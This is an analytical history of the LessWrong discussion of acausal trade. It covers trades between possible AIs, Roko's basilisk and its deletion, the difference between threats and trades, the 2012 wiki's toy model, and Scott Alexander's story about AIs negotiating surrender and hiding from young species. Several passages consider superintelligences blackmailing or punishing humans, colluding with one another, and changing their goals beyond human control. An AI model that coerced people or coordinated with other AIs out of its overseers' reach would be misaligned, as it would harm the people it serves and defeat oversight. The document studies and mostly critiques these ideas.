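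The example also makes Nesov's reply to orthonormal more precise. Let *p* be the probability of the friendly AI and *h* the share of the universe that humans receive whichever AI is built. Without a deal, the humans' average is *p* and the maximiser's is 1 − *p*. With a deal, these averages become √*h* and 1 − *h*. Both sides gain if *h* is between *p*² and *p*.

| Chance of a friendly AI | Least share worth accepting for humans | Greatest share worth giving for the maximiser |
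|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

The maximiser would give up at most a share of the universe equal to *p*, the chance that it might have lost, which is roughly what Nesov had claimed. Even a smaller share can benefit the humans. If the chance of a friendly AI is 1 per cent, a guaranteed half of 1 per cent of the universe raises their average from 0.01 to about 0.07. But if humans also valued every part of the universe equally, they would need more than *p* and the maximiser would give less than *p*, so no deal would be possible.

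With a fair coin, any human share between 25 and 50 per cent benefits both sides. Humans would prefer a share close to 50 and the maximiser would prefer one close to 25. If each AI assumes a different split, they have no deal. Cousin_it openly set this problem aside by assuming that both AIs somehow know a single best bargain.

He had a proposal for the missing mechanism, which he dated to 2010. It requires each AI to know the other's source code. Each keeps its side of the bargain only if it can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that one will keep it if and only if the other does. If both are built this way, a theorem of logic guarantees that the proof exists. If either tries to cheat, there is no proof and the trade does not happen. Alice's two AIs suit this mechanism because they differ only in their goals and share a past in which both were on the same computer. Neither would be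 true of most agents in Dai's global trade.

Other readers disagreed about whether the friendly AI has any motive to take part. One thought it depends on what the AI is for. If it looks after people in its own universe, it shouldn't give up more than half of that universe to paperclips, but it should if it also cares about people in a universe where the maximiser won. Another argued that a machine that would spare humans wouldn't really be a paperclip maximiser. The reply was that the name describes the machine's goal, and an agent whose only goal is paperclips may still get more of them by cooperating.

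### Nesov's ranking of June 2010

The subject came up again in an open-topic thread on LessWrong. Nesov had argued that even a small error in an AI's values could cost humanity almost everything of value in the future. Another participant questioned whether getting 100 per cent of the reachable universe would be a hundred times better than 1 per cent. If it wouldn't, a small share might be enough, and humanity had some chance of getting one from an AI that didn't share its values.

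Nesov objected that only those who control something can bargain, and that people control nothing once the AI is using their atoms for other purposes. The participant reminded him of Nelson's scheme, in which humans need control in only some of the possibilities that the AI takes into account. There might even be benevolent aliens who would reward an AI for treating humans well. Nesov admitted that he had forgotten this, although he had imagined the restoration of humanity a year earlier. He said he was still unsure how well the argument worked because he had no formal model of it.

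He then concluded, in a result he called surprising, that although a friendly AI is by far the best outcome, an unfriendly one is much better than a disaster that ends civilisation and leaves no AI behind. He argued that people should therefore replace extinction with an unfriendly AI if they can, as long as doing so reduces the chance of a friendly AI only negligibly.

The reasoning follows the counterfactual mugging, with the question of which AI gets built replacing the coin toss. The unfriendly AI is in the position of Omega's victim after losing the toss, and gives a small part of its world to human values. The friendly AI that people might have built is in Omega's position, and would have rewarded the unfriendly AI with part of another world. After extinction, no one is left to make this trade, so friendly AIs in other possible worlds have one fewer trading partner.

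The ranking depends entirely on the trade. Without trade, a universe full of paperclips is worth no more to humans than an empty one, and it may be worse for others. One reply pointed out that an unfriendly AI could reach nearby aliens who might otherwise have built a better AI. Someone else doubted that the absence of a single all-powerful AI would be a disaster. The ranking could also encourage recklessness. One commenter suggested that anybody who knew how to build an unfriendly AI should keep one locked away, ready to launch if doom seemed certain, but conceded that this could easily go wrong.

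Nesov argued that people also couldn't rely on the trade and give up on building a friendly AI, because if nobody builds friendly AIs, unfriendly ones have no reason to give humans a share. In the coin-toss example, the most the maximiser will give falls to zero along with *p*. When someone later asked whether he still believed his ranking, he said that it remained his best guess but that he was significantly less certain, because other analogies led to different answers. He also couldn't see how anyone could use it.

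### Richer worlds and too many partners

Another reply in the open thread defended the view that 100 per cent of the universe might be a hundred times better than 1 per cent. A friendly AI with more resources than its own world needs could use the surplus to trade with unfriendly AIs in other worlds. Expected utility adds up the value of different worlds, so the benefits needn't diminish as the number of worlds grows, even if returns diminish within each world. The reply also suggested that some worlds may have vastly greater resources than ours, perhaps because their physical laws allow far more computation. Agents there might trade a small share of their world for a large share of ours, and humanity might eventually get most of what it values this way.

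Whether such terms are worth accepting depends on how the parties value extra resources. Suppose a world has a million times our resources, and its owner offers 0.001 per cent of them, or ten times everything in our universe, for 90 per cent of ours. If the owner values all resources equally, it gives up far more than it gets. But if both parties have the square-root values used above and give the two worlds equal weight, the owner loses about 0.005 and gains about 0.95, while humanity goes from 1 to about 3.5. Trade with a richer world therefore looks attractive if its owner has more than it can put to good use, not simply because it is rich.

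Apparently it was Nesov who argued, in a further reply, that a friendly AI should treat its own world mainly as a resource to trade for whatever it values, wherever that is easiest to produce. Even unfriendly AIs elsewhere would make the whole collection of worlds richer. On Earth a stronger agent can seize a weaker one's atoms, but nobody can seize anything in another possible world, so most unfamiliar superintelligences would be good trading partners. This argument leaves out threats. A reader of *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* later noted that the case gets more complicated if one AI tries to blackmail the other from the world that didn't happen.

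The other participant agreed, assuming that trade between worlds was possible at all, but asked how partners would find each other when there were so many potential ones. The reply was that people already face the same problem when they plan for the future. They can't pick out each of the countless ways that next year might go, but they can still judge which actions make things better overall, and an AI might similarly trade with possible worlds "in bulk".

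Someone later asked whether the futures likely enough to matter weren't a far smaller set. The writer of the answer agreed that the analogy was bad and no longer thought global acausal trade was probably feasible, although its theoretical possibility still seemed secure. The objection is strong because evidence about the present rules out most futures, but an agent that bargains with all possible worlds can't use what it sees to dismiss any of them. It has to estimate what they all want and how each would respond to its choice.

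### The words "acausal trade"

In the 2009 discussion, Nesov wrote about possible worlds trading and about "counterfactual trade". In the June 2010 open thread, the participant who reminded Nesov of Nelson's scheme used the term "acausal trade" and also wrote about humans serving as acausal bargaining chips between distant civilisations. These are the earliest datable uses found so far, but the participant didn't define the term or present it as new, so it was probably already in use, and it remains uncertain who coined it or when.

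"Acausal trade" is a slightly broader term than "counterfactual trade", which suits Alice's AIs because only one of them ever runs. "Acausal trade" also covers partners who both exist but are too far apart to affect each other, and people can use the term without deciding whether the other world is real.

People used the term "acausal trade" for some time before they had anywhere to look it up. After a LessWrong meetup in Seattle, someone posted an argument that all AIs that trade acausally should act as if they had the same goals. Dai had concluded more or less the same thing in 2009, but the poster had never seen the argument before and couldn't find a good introduction to acausal trade to link to. Fox wrote the LessWrong wiki article *Acausal Trade*, which dates from 12 March 2012, almost three years after Dai's post. Nesov was among those who edited it.

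## The deleted post of July 2010 and its effect on the discussion

A month after Nesov judged an unfriendly AI preferable to extinction, another LessWrong regular, known as Roko, argued in a post that the reasoning behind acausal trade could also produce threats. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for five years. Many people outside the forum first heard of acausal trade because of the deletion and ban.

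### The quantum billionaire

On 22 July 2010, Roko posted "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", about people who gave heavily to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. According to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, the post described the guilt of neglecting one's family for the cause. Some donors to the Singularity Institute, where Roko was an intern, had partners who threatened to leave them over their donations.

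Roko offered a remedy the next day in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". If the many-worlds interpretation is true, someone who buys a lottery ticket will win in some Everett branch, so Roko proposed buying one and firmly committing to give any winnings to AI research. The scheme also involved acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, presumably to get them to spare the humans there. A few lucky donors could then help people in many branches besides their own. When someone asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure".

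The many-worlds interpretation doesn't improve the odds of a lottery. Suppose a $1 ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning $5 million. Buying it puts $5 million into one branch in ten million, while donating the dollar puts $1 into every branch. The ticket is better only if $5 million in one branch does more good than $10 million spread evenly across ten million branches.

The post became notorious for a different passage. Yudkowsky had proposed that a friendly AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Roko suggested that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than their entire disposable income. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, so the AI would arrive sooner and save more lives. Those who had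 never thought about existential risk would enjoy the new world, while perhaps the less generous half of those working to reduce it would suffer. Roko added that thinking this way made a person more likely to be punished. The lottery ticket was a cheap way to avoid punishment, since a donor who had pledged her winnings would have kept her side of the bargain.

Roko meant this as an objection to CEV. A commenter pointed out that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob, and wanted a design that couldn't use negative incentives against people who were trying to help. Many later retellings reversed his point and presented the argument as an appeal for money.

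### The deletion

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in a reply written partly in capitals, which is reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give an AI a motive to carry out the threat. He thought it obvious that one should "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", though he couldn't yet prove it. He said that any trades worth making could be left to a friendly AI. He said he was banning the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail, although he doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough to give them one.

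Yudkowsky's mention of nightmares referred to Roko's remark that one person at the Singularity Institute was already having them. Yudkowsky quoted the remark at the top of his reply, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* later attributed it to Yudkowsky himself.

Within four hours Yudkowsky had removed Roko's post and all the comments, leaving a notice that the original had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko deleted everything else he had written on the site and left. He returned briefly a few months later to say that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. In February 2013 Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit, but LessWrong kept its ban on the topic until October 2015.

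Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, had promptly published it. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right but had worried that somebody might repair it. Since no reader stood to gain from any version, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He admitted that he should have made clear at the time that he didn't believe an AI based on CEV would torture anyone.

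His 2010 comment only partly supports this. In it, he doubted that anyone could think about a blackmailer in enough detail, but he also warned that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things". The comment never says that the story about CEV was wrong. Outsiders had some reason to conclude that he took the danger seriously, but much less reason to conclude that the forum's members accepted the argument.

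### Why the threat fails

The Alignment Forum article reduces the argument to two agents, Alice and a later AI named Bob. Bob does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice knows Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay, although nothing Bob does can affect her decision.

Alice's money can help to create Bob, so causation runs in one direction here, and a LessWrong reader therefore asked why anyone called the case acausal. People who build an AI designed to reward its builders are making an ordinary investment. But in Roko's story nobody designs the AI to punish anyone. It adopts a policy of punishment because people who predicted that policy would have behaved differently.

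Most commenters in 2010 rejected the argument, objecting that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people for past decisions. A causal decision theorist can rely on this objection, but Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014 that he couldn't, because theories like his, which recommend cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, call it into question. An agent who pays Omega after losing the coin toss similarly accepts a cost for the sake of a policy.

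Suppose Bob gains *g* if Alice helps and loses *c* if he punishes her. She helps with probability *q* if his policy is to punish refusal, and with probability *r* if it isn't. The policy benefits him only if (*q* − *r*)*g* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*. If *g* is 100, *c* is 1 and *r* is 10 per cent, the policy benefits him even if it raises the chance of help only to 11 per cent. A superintelligence may need very few resources to punish someone, so the objection that punishment wastes resources is weak by itself. But if *q* and *r* are equal, Bob gains nothing from the policy, however small *c* is.

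Bob has no reason to carry out his threat if Alice ignores threats, or if she can't tell an AI that would really punish her from one that wouldn't. In the second case she may be terrified and give away all her money, but her fear depends on what she imagines and not on Bob's actual policy. Yudkowsky made this point by comparing the threat to a prisoner's dilemma in which Bob defects by letting Alice believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. To rule that out, she would need very detailed knowledge of him. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth could acquire this knowledge even by trying, and saw no reason to try, since success would only make the threat real.

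For a friendly AI, *c* also includes the suffering of the person it punishes. Yudkowsky said there was about zero probability that such an AI would torture people for not helping, and that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one.

He also noted in the original discussion that one could just as easily imagine an AI with the opposite demands. Roko made a similar objection in 2020, when he compared his argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A different god might punish that belief. The objection works well against blackmailers picked from all possible minds, but less well against Roko's original example, because people were trying to build an AI of that kind and nobody was trying to build its opposite.

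### Threats and trades

A trade leaves both sides better off than if they had ignored each other, while a threat leaves one side worse off, even if that side gives in. Suppose that helping lowers Alice's payoff by 1, a reward from Bob raises it by 3, and a punishment lowers it by 10.

| | Alice helps | Alice refuses | Bob ignores Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob offers a reward** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob threatens punishment** | −1 | −10 | 0 |

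Once Bob's policy is fixed and Alice knows it, helping is better for her in both rows. The rows differ when she considers what sort of agent to be. If Bob can predict that she accepts good offers, he has a reason to make one, and she gets 2. If he can predict that she gives in to threats, she gets −1, but if he predicts that she never does, he has no reason to threaten her and she gets 0. The FDT agent who refuses to pay Schwarz's blackmailer a dollar relies on the same reasoning.

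Whether an arrangement is an offer or a threat depends on what would have happened without it, which can be hard to say. A commenter discussing the end of the ban suggested a milder AI that gives two million dollars of income to people who helped and one million to everyone else. This is an offer if everyone would otherwise have received one million. But if everyone would otherwise have received a million and a half, it is a threat to people who didn't help, who would lose half a million.

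A reader of the November 2014 LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* pointed out that a blackmailer might also commit himself to punishing Alice whether or not he gains by it. She would then do better to give in, and each side would want to commit first, as in the dispute over Nelson's deterrent. Yudkowsky has since suggested a response that doesn't depend on who commits first. If two people have to divide $10 and one insists on $6 or nothing, the other should agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The first player then gets a little less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more than half. This requires some shared idea of a fair division, and it deters only players who care about their average winnings. Nobody had proved either that any of the forum's decision theories leads to an outcome free of blackmail or that agents following them would give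 in to it.

The ignorance that protects people from Roko's AI also prevents them from trading with it. If Alice can't tell whether Bob would reward her, he has no more reason to reward her than to punish her. Yudkowsky's advice to leave acausal trades to a friendly AI fits this conclusion. Two AIs might know each other well enough to trade, but then they could also threaten each other. A policy of refusing threats would therefore matter much more to them than it does to people.

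### Silence and publicity

The ban soon provoked a threat from the user waitingforgodel, who described in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* a commitment to raise existential risk by 0.0001 per cent whenever Yudkowsky censored a post. The method was to email or telephone people in support of a law that waitingforgodel considered harmful. Yudkowsky didn't give in. waitingforgodel also planned a website that would republish posts as they were deleted.

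In December 2010, LessWrong users debated whether to warn newcomers that one topic was off limits. A new member who had already searched for it didn't understand the concern. Another participant compared the situation to an imaginary group of early nanotechnologists who fear their machines could destroy the world. Only they know enough to find out whether such machines are possible, but the cautious ones want silence until the theory is complete. The participant thought the danger in decision theory was an illusion and that secrecy was slowing the work that would show this. According to RationalWiki, most of the deleted comments argued against Roko, so the moderators had also removed what might have reassured anxious readers. Some of these readers wrote to RationalWiki for help.

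Some of this caution spread to acausal trade in general. In 2012, in reply to the Seattle meetup's argument about shared goals, the user JenniferRM advised against speculating aloud about such things before working through several rounds of implications. JenniferRM compared the subject to a neighbourhood that adults should check before taking children there. Another user joked that it was dangerous to recommend secrecy in public. Others in the thread discussed the argument quite freely, so the ban hadn't stopped people from talking about the subject, though it's impossible to know how many posts people decided not to write. Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, concluded in 2023 that acausal trade involves no powerful information hazards that survive careful thought.

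Outside LessWrong, the ban made the argument famous. People had begun calling it "Roko's basilisk" in 2011, after a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that harms anyone who sees it. In June 2014, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a post on the community site MetaFilter, introduced acausal trade to its readers as something Yudkowsky didn't consider provably safe to discuss. Slate published David Auerbach's article on the argument in July, and the webcomic xkcd included a joke about it in November.

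LessWrong users were dismayed that newcomers would learn about the episode from RationalWiki, whose article was the top Google result. In the xkcd thread, one user answered that Yudkowsky could hardly complain, having censored the subject on his own site. Ilya Shpitser advised him to admit that he had overreacted and to stop using phrases like "Newcomb-like problems", which perhaps ten people in the world understood.

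Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members held all the beliefs needed to make the basilisk dangerous to them. The Alignment Forum article replies that critics had offered no evidence for such claims beyond the moderation itself. A 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers provides a little evidence. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 8.8 per cent had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, another 11.8 per cent had felt anxious about it but said they worried about everything, and 79.4 per cent had felt none. The respondents chose to take part, and people can be anxious about an argument they reject, so the survey can't show how many readers believed it.

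The episode still influences how outsiders see these ideas. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an article in an academic journal, treats such thought experiments as a form of implicit religion. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a criticism of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some people worried about AI reject every version of the basilisk, but still uses the story as evidence of the powers they attribute to a superintelligence.

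## The 2012 wiki article and its toy model

Fox wrote the wiki article on acausal trade in March 2012, almost three years after LessWrong members began writing about trade between possible worlds. It defines acausal trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. This definition is the same in the copy that LessWrong's staff reposted in 2020 and in the version last edited in June 2025. Some other parts of the article must have been written after 2012, because they mention functional decision theory, which got its name in 2017. The EA Forum's entry, *Acausal Trade*, follows the definition closely but calls this kind of cooperation "speculative".

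The article also traced the idea's history, starting with Hofstadter and superrationality. Its example is a game of his in which twenty players can each ask for a billion dollars and get it only if nobody else asks. This is a different game from the one in his letter to twenty friends. If all the players follow the same policy, the best one is to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one player then asks about 38 per cent of the time, so each player wins about $19 million on average. The game is an odd way to introduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because its players need to act differently from one another.

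The article then turns to Drescher, whose agents are similar enough for each to infer the other's choice from its own. In acausal trade, which goes "one step beyond this", the agents needn't be alike or want the same things, and neither needs to know what the other is like or whether it exists. An agent may therefore have to estimate how likely a suitable partner is to exist. The article suggests that a superintelligent AI would expect other superintelligent AIs to exist, because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal.

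*Acausal Trade* lists four ways an agent might predict its partner. The agent might know the partner's source code, know that their minds work alike, simulate or analyse the partner, or know only that the partner is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal and a use for resources. The article argues that the best programs must cooperate, because if one agent could do best by defecting, so could the other, and both would end up worse off.

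This last argument is Hofstadter's again. It works only if the two agents' positions are symmetrical, so it still needs some of the similarity that the article had just dropped as a requirement. The article also classes acausal trade under updateless decision theory but explains it in evidential terms, treating an agent's decision as strong evidence of what the other will do. One reader of the 2020 copy thought the article confusing, full of dubious assertions and wrong in various details, but later called that too harsh and praised its organisation. The article did get at least one detail wrong, dating Drescher's book to 1996 instead of 2006.

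### Time and space

The article's toy model has two agents, T and S, and two resources, time and space. T can do the most with time, and S can do the most with space. Each agent may be in a world rich in time or one rich in space. If T's world is rich in space, T can achieve little for itself but could achieve a lot for S.

The article has no numbers, so this example adds some. Suppose T values only goods that take a lot of time to make, and S values only goods that take a lot of space. They live in separate worlds, each equally likely to be rich in time or in space. An agent can make 10 units of the good its world favours or 1 unit of the other. To trade, each makes whatever its world favours, no matter who wants it. The table shows how many units each agent gets of the good it values, with T's number first.

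| T's world | S's world | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in time | Rich in space | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Rich in space | Rich in time | 1, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Rich in time | Rich in time | 10, 1 | 20, 0 |
| Rich in space | Rich in space | 1, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Average** | | **5.5, 5.5** | **10, 10** |

Trade nearly doubles what each agent can expect to get. As in Nesov's 2009 model, the gain comes from making each good where it takes the fewest resources, which economists call comparative advantage. Nesov's agents were always better at making what the other wanted, while in the wiki's model this depends on chance. Zach Stein-Perlman returned to the idea in an April 2026 post, "Universes can specialize".

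T can't be sure that S exists or will do its part. Let *q* be the probability that S exists and reciprocates. Trading gives T an average of 5 units from its own world, where it makes time goods half the time, and 5*q* from S's world. The total, 5 + 5*q*, is more than 5.5 whenever *q* is above 0.1. In general, T gains from trading only if *q* is greater than the smaller output divided by the larger one. If T could make both goods equally well everywhere, it would gain nothing from trade even with a perfectly reliable partner.

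T's decision depends on when it makes this comparison. If T first learns that its own world is rich in space and then disregards the worlds where it isn't, it loses 1 unit for certain by giving. There is only a 50% chance that S's world is rich in time, so T can expect 5*q* in return and should give only if *q* is above 0.2. If T also learns that S's world is rich in space, it has nothing to gain and should refuse at any value of *q*. An updateless agent would give in all these cases as long as *q* is above 0.1, for the same reason that it pays Omega after losing the toss.

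The model also requires that T value time goods in S's world, even though T will never see them, and that each agent predict the other's policy. The article assumes unlimited computing power, which lets the agents make these predictions. It treats the choice of T's program as a search through all possible programs for the one that gives T the highest expected value. It concludes that the trade will happen if each agent finds that the best case is one where the other has the "trading" feature.

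That doesn't quite follow. T does best when S trades and T keeps everything, which gives T 10.5. If S never trades, T still does better by keeping everything, with 5.5 rather than 5. The model, like Nesov's, is a prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds, and a search for the best program will settle on a trading program only if S's behaviour depends on which program T has.

The article adds that with more complicated goals, an agent can do favours for many possible partners and weight its effort by how likely each one is to exist. What it gives and what it gets should then roughly balance, at least for very intelligent agents. But spreading favours around doesn't make improbable partners worth helping. Suppose there are *N* kinds of partner, each existing with probability *p*, and every agent divides its gifts equally among all the other kinds. T then has *N* times as many possible benefactors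 but gets only an *N*th of what each one gives, so it still gains only if *p* is above 0.1.

Some readers were unsure what the agents in a trade would give each other. One asked on LessWrong whether humanity was supposed to simulate any agents that would simulate humans in return. The reply was that humans should give another agent what it wants if it would do the same for them in other conditions. In the article's model, T's side of the trade is to run S's program, but only because an agent here is just a program and S can make the best use of the space. Another reader imagined one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants smiles, and saw no reason for either to think the other was similar enough to cooperate with. The reader added that if the two AIs could check on each other, it would be misleading to call the trade acausal.

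### Cheating and caring

The article answers two objections. The first is that an agent could cheat by backing out at the last moment, and the reply is that a good enough partner would have predicted this. In the model, suppose S trades only if it predicts that T will, and its prediction is right with probability *a*. An honest T expects 5 + 5*a*. A cheating T expects 5.5 from its own world and 5(1 − *a*) from S's, or 10.5 − 5*a* in total. T does better by being honest if *a* is above 0.55. The Stanford Encyclopedia's formula for Lewis's comparison gives the same threshold.

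Fifty-five per cent accuracy is only slightly better than a coin toss, but S has to achieve it when predicting an agent it has never observed. Causal decision theory holds S's choice fixed, so on that view T still gains half a unit on average by cheating.

The second objection is that an agent can hardly care about beings that it will never meet and that may not exist. The article replies that people do this all the time. They get upset about the suffering of distant strangers and of people who died long ago. They may regret the loss of an archaeological treasure even when other reports suggest it never existed, and they get attached to fictional characters.

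These examples show that such concern is possible, but trade also depends on how strong it is. If T values a unit in S's world only *w* times as much as one in its own, trading is worth 5 + 5*qw*, and T should trade only if *qw* is above 0.1. If *w* is 0.2, S must be more than 50 per cent likely to reciprocate, and if *w* is below 0.1, T shouldn't trade even with a partner it is sure of. Many people cry over a character in a novel, but few would give up a tenth of their income to help one. A machine that values paperclips equally wherever they are has a *w* of 1, and one that values only the paperclips on its own planet has a *w* of zero. The reply therefore works only for some agents, and whether people would build that kind is a separate question.

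According to the article, a weak partner may have too little to offer. In the model, S must be able to make more than 1 unit for T in a good world, or T will always do better on its own. Agents that can't predict each other won't trade either.

One participant in the discussion of *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argued in 2026 that the idea is about coordination rather than trade, with several agents, or one agent at several times, each carrying out their part of a shared policy. On this view, choosing policies updatelessly makes good use of existing coordination but doesn't help establish it among agents who hadn't been thinking about one another. The toy model also leaves out how such agents would establish coordination.

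### One utility function for everyone?

The argument from the Seattle meetup, posted in June 2012, involves many agents instead of just T and S. Suppose the universe is big enough to contain many AIs that will never meet, and that most of them use something like timeless or updateless decision theory. Each works out which goals the others are likely to have and trades with them all. It will then trade away most of its influence over its own region, so its original goal will have only a minor effect on what it does. All the AIs will act as if they shared one combined utility function, much as Dai had suggested in 2009. The poster asked where the argument had gone wrong.

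One commenter responded by asking whether everyone ends up with the same utility function in ordinary trade. Someone replied that in a sense they do. According to the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. They then act as if they were jointly maximising a single measure of welfare that gives more weight to those who started with more to bargain with. Someone also commented that people in ordinary markets have to model one another's thinking too, so "acausal" economics is only an extreme case of the normal kind.

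T and S fit this description. Each makes whatever its world favours, as an agent would if it valued time goods and space goods equally. But T still wants only time goods, and it gets more of them than it would without trade. The same is true if a hundred agents have a hundred different goals and each agent's world favours one of the hundred goods at random. T can then expect 1.09 units of the good it wants without trade, and 10 units from all the worlds together with trade, even though T's own world makes that good only one time in a hundred. The poster was right that an AI's original goal might have little influence on what it does locally, but this needn't be bad for the goal.

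Several people in the thread thought that it would be bad. One called it a poor bargain to give up influence over one's own region for a small say in everything else, and suggested that AIs should instead give up influence over faraway places, which matter more to whoever lives there. The commenter's example used two alien species from a 2009 story by Yudkowsky: the Babyeaters, who eat their young, and the Superhappies, who want to rid everyone of pain. Under this proposal, humanity's AI would have to leave the Babyeaters alone, and the Superhappies' AI would have to let humans keep their pain. This might be a sensible treaty between AIs that could reach each other's territory, but AIs that can never meet have no influence over faraway places to give up.

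Another commenter imagined an alien race so hostile to human values that each side's AI would destroy its own creators to please the other. But if both species care more about surviving than about the other's destruction, both would lose by such a deal, so neither AI would have reason to accept it. A milder comment was that people may care mainly about the humans who exist now, which in the model means they have a low *w*. An AI built for such people wouldn't give up much of humanity's share for distant resources.

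The more serious objection was that an AI can't know what the others want. One commenter thought this would require either a universal system of goals or information that travels faster than light. The poster suggested that an AI could estimate which goals are common by predicting what kinds of planets there are and how life might evolve on them. The commenter wasn't convinced, because evolution can produce almost arbitrary preferences. In Fisherian runaway, a preference for a trait and the trait itself reinforce each other over generations. The usual example is the peacock's tail. The commenter conceded that no species would acquire a preference for its own immediate destruction this way.

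This commenter argued that trade can work only if alien goals form clusters that are specific enough to act on and probable enough to matter alongside the goals of the AI's own makers, which the AI can observe directly. The poster replied that the resources behind a goal matter more than the chance that it occurs anywhere. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a million AIs share some goal, for example, amounts to a thousand such AIs on average. The commenter thought these numbers were made up and asked whether the clusters would be coherent, given how much humans disagree about government, sex and the moral status of the unborn.

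The sceptic had the stronger argument on this point. A large universe can make up for a goal being rare, but not for other agents not knowing what the goal is. In the example with a hundred agents, T's gain depends on the other ninety-nine all knowing that somebody wants time goods. Stuart Armstrong gave a partial answer in 2017 in a sequence of posts also called *Acausal Trade*. Simple goals are easier for distant agents to think of and so to serve. They are also likely to come up often, even among agents who start from different assumptions about what else exists. This helps a paperclip maximiser much more than it helps humanity. Even a simple goal can be useless for trade. Armstrong's example was an agent that wants the largest possible network in which every node knows every other node's name, since nobody in another world can add to that network.

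Computation was also a problem, because to learn exactly what another AI wants, an AI might have to simulate one that is simulating it. The proof-based bargain that cousin_it had described avoids this, because each AI looks for a proof about the other instead of running it. But each AI needs the other's source code, and the AIs in this thread were still guessing at each other's goals. One participant suggested a simpler model, with robots that lay tiles of different colours, but nobody in the thread developed it. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch later described a looser version of the shared utility function, in which each civilisation has some influence over what a whole "acausal society" values.

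### The Demiurge's Older Brother

Many readers first came across these ideas in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He reposted it on his blog Slate Star Codex in March 2017 and said he had written it about five years earlier. The *'Sci-Fi' directory* of Gwern, a writer who helped edit the wiki article, lists a story by Alexander called "Fermi Paradox" under 2011. The two are almost certainly the same story, since *The Demiurge's Older Brother* is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a vast and ancient universe shows no sign of other civilisations. The story therefore most likely dates from 2011, probably some months before the wiki article.

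The story begins more than two billion years ago, when an AI called 9-tsiak wakes up near the centre of a galaxy. It calculates that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence, and that any older one could easily destroy it. It therefore simulates the oldest one, Older Brother, and tries to negotiate a surrender by threatening to build terrible weapons. Older Brother replies that it didn't know it was the oldest either when it first woke up, so it is negotiating a surrender too.

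The two agree that whichever turns out to be stronger will protect the other's values where this isn't too inconvenient. Some AIs might leave each other their own territory, while others might perform a "values handshake" and both adopt an average of their two sets of values. In a handshake, the AIs actually change their goals to a shared utility function like the one in the 2012 thread. Alexander used the phrase again for a wider audience in an April Fools' essay, which Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) released as a recording. The essay speculates about the nature of God using acausal trade, value handshakes, the counterfactual mugging and other ideas.

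Older Brother then makes a second demand, that 9-tsiak spare any living species that might one day create a superintelligence and hide from that species completely. 9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage. Older Brother cites Parfit's hitchhiker and promises that, if it does exist, it will destroy every AI that hasn't made this commitment. In the last scene, set on Earth in 2114, a man asks humanity's own AI why no aliens ever came. The AI answers that it stopped them, although it is only sixty years old.

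The story explains clearly how an agent could bargain with someone it has only imagined, but the bargain isn't acausal trade in the wiki's sense, because the AIs expect to meet, and the stronger one can then check what the other has done and punish it. The second demand is also closer to a threat than to a trade. The story can't be tested as a solution to the Fermi paradox, because the sky would look the same whether the AIs were hiding perfectly or didn't exist.

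Readers of the repost found other gaps. One pointed out that an AI deciding whether to spare young species already exists, and nothing it does can change that. It might do better to make peace with other AIs and conquer any species that hasn't built one yet. Another thought the terms would depend on military technology. If destroying a star system is much easier than defending it, even a weak AI can insist on an equal share. If a weak AI can destroy only its own systems, it will get much less, and if it can't even do that, it has nothing to bargain with. Two parties who will never meet can't threaten each other's stars, so true acausal trade lacks this kind of leverage.

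Another reader noticed that the story assumes diminishing returns. An AI that values every paperclip equally would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of filling the whole universe with paperclips than be certain of filling half of it. The reader is right if the AIs are only dividing a fixed amount of space. T and S also value every unit equally and still gain by trading, but only because each can sometimes make a unit of the other's good with fewer resources than a unit of its own.

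## Bostrom's 2014 proposal to build an AI that others can trade with cheaply

The AIs in the wiki's model and in Alexander's story already have their goals when they start to trade. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) asked what goal people could give an AI so that AIs it will never meet could trade with it using few resources. He meant this as a fallback in case someone builds a superintelligent AI before anyone knows how to give it human values.

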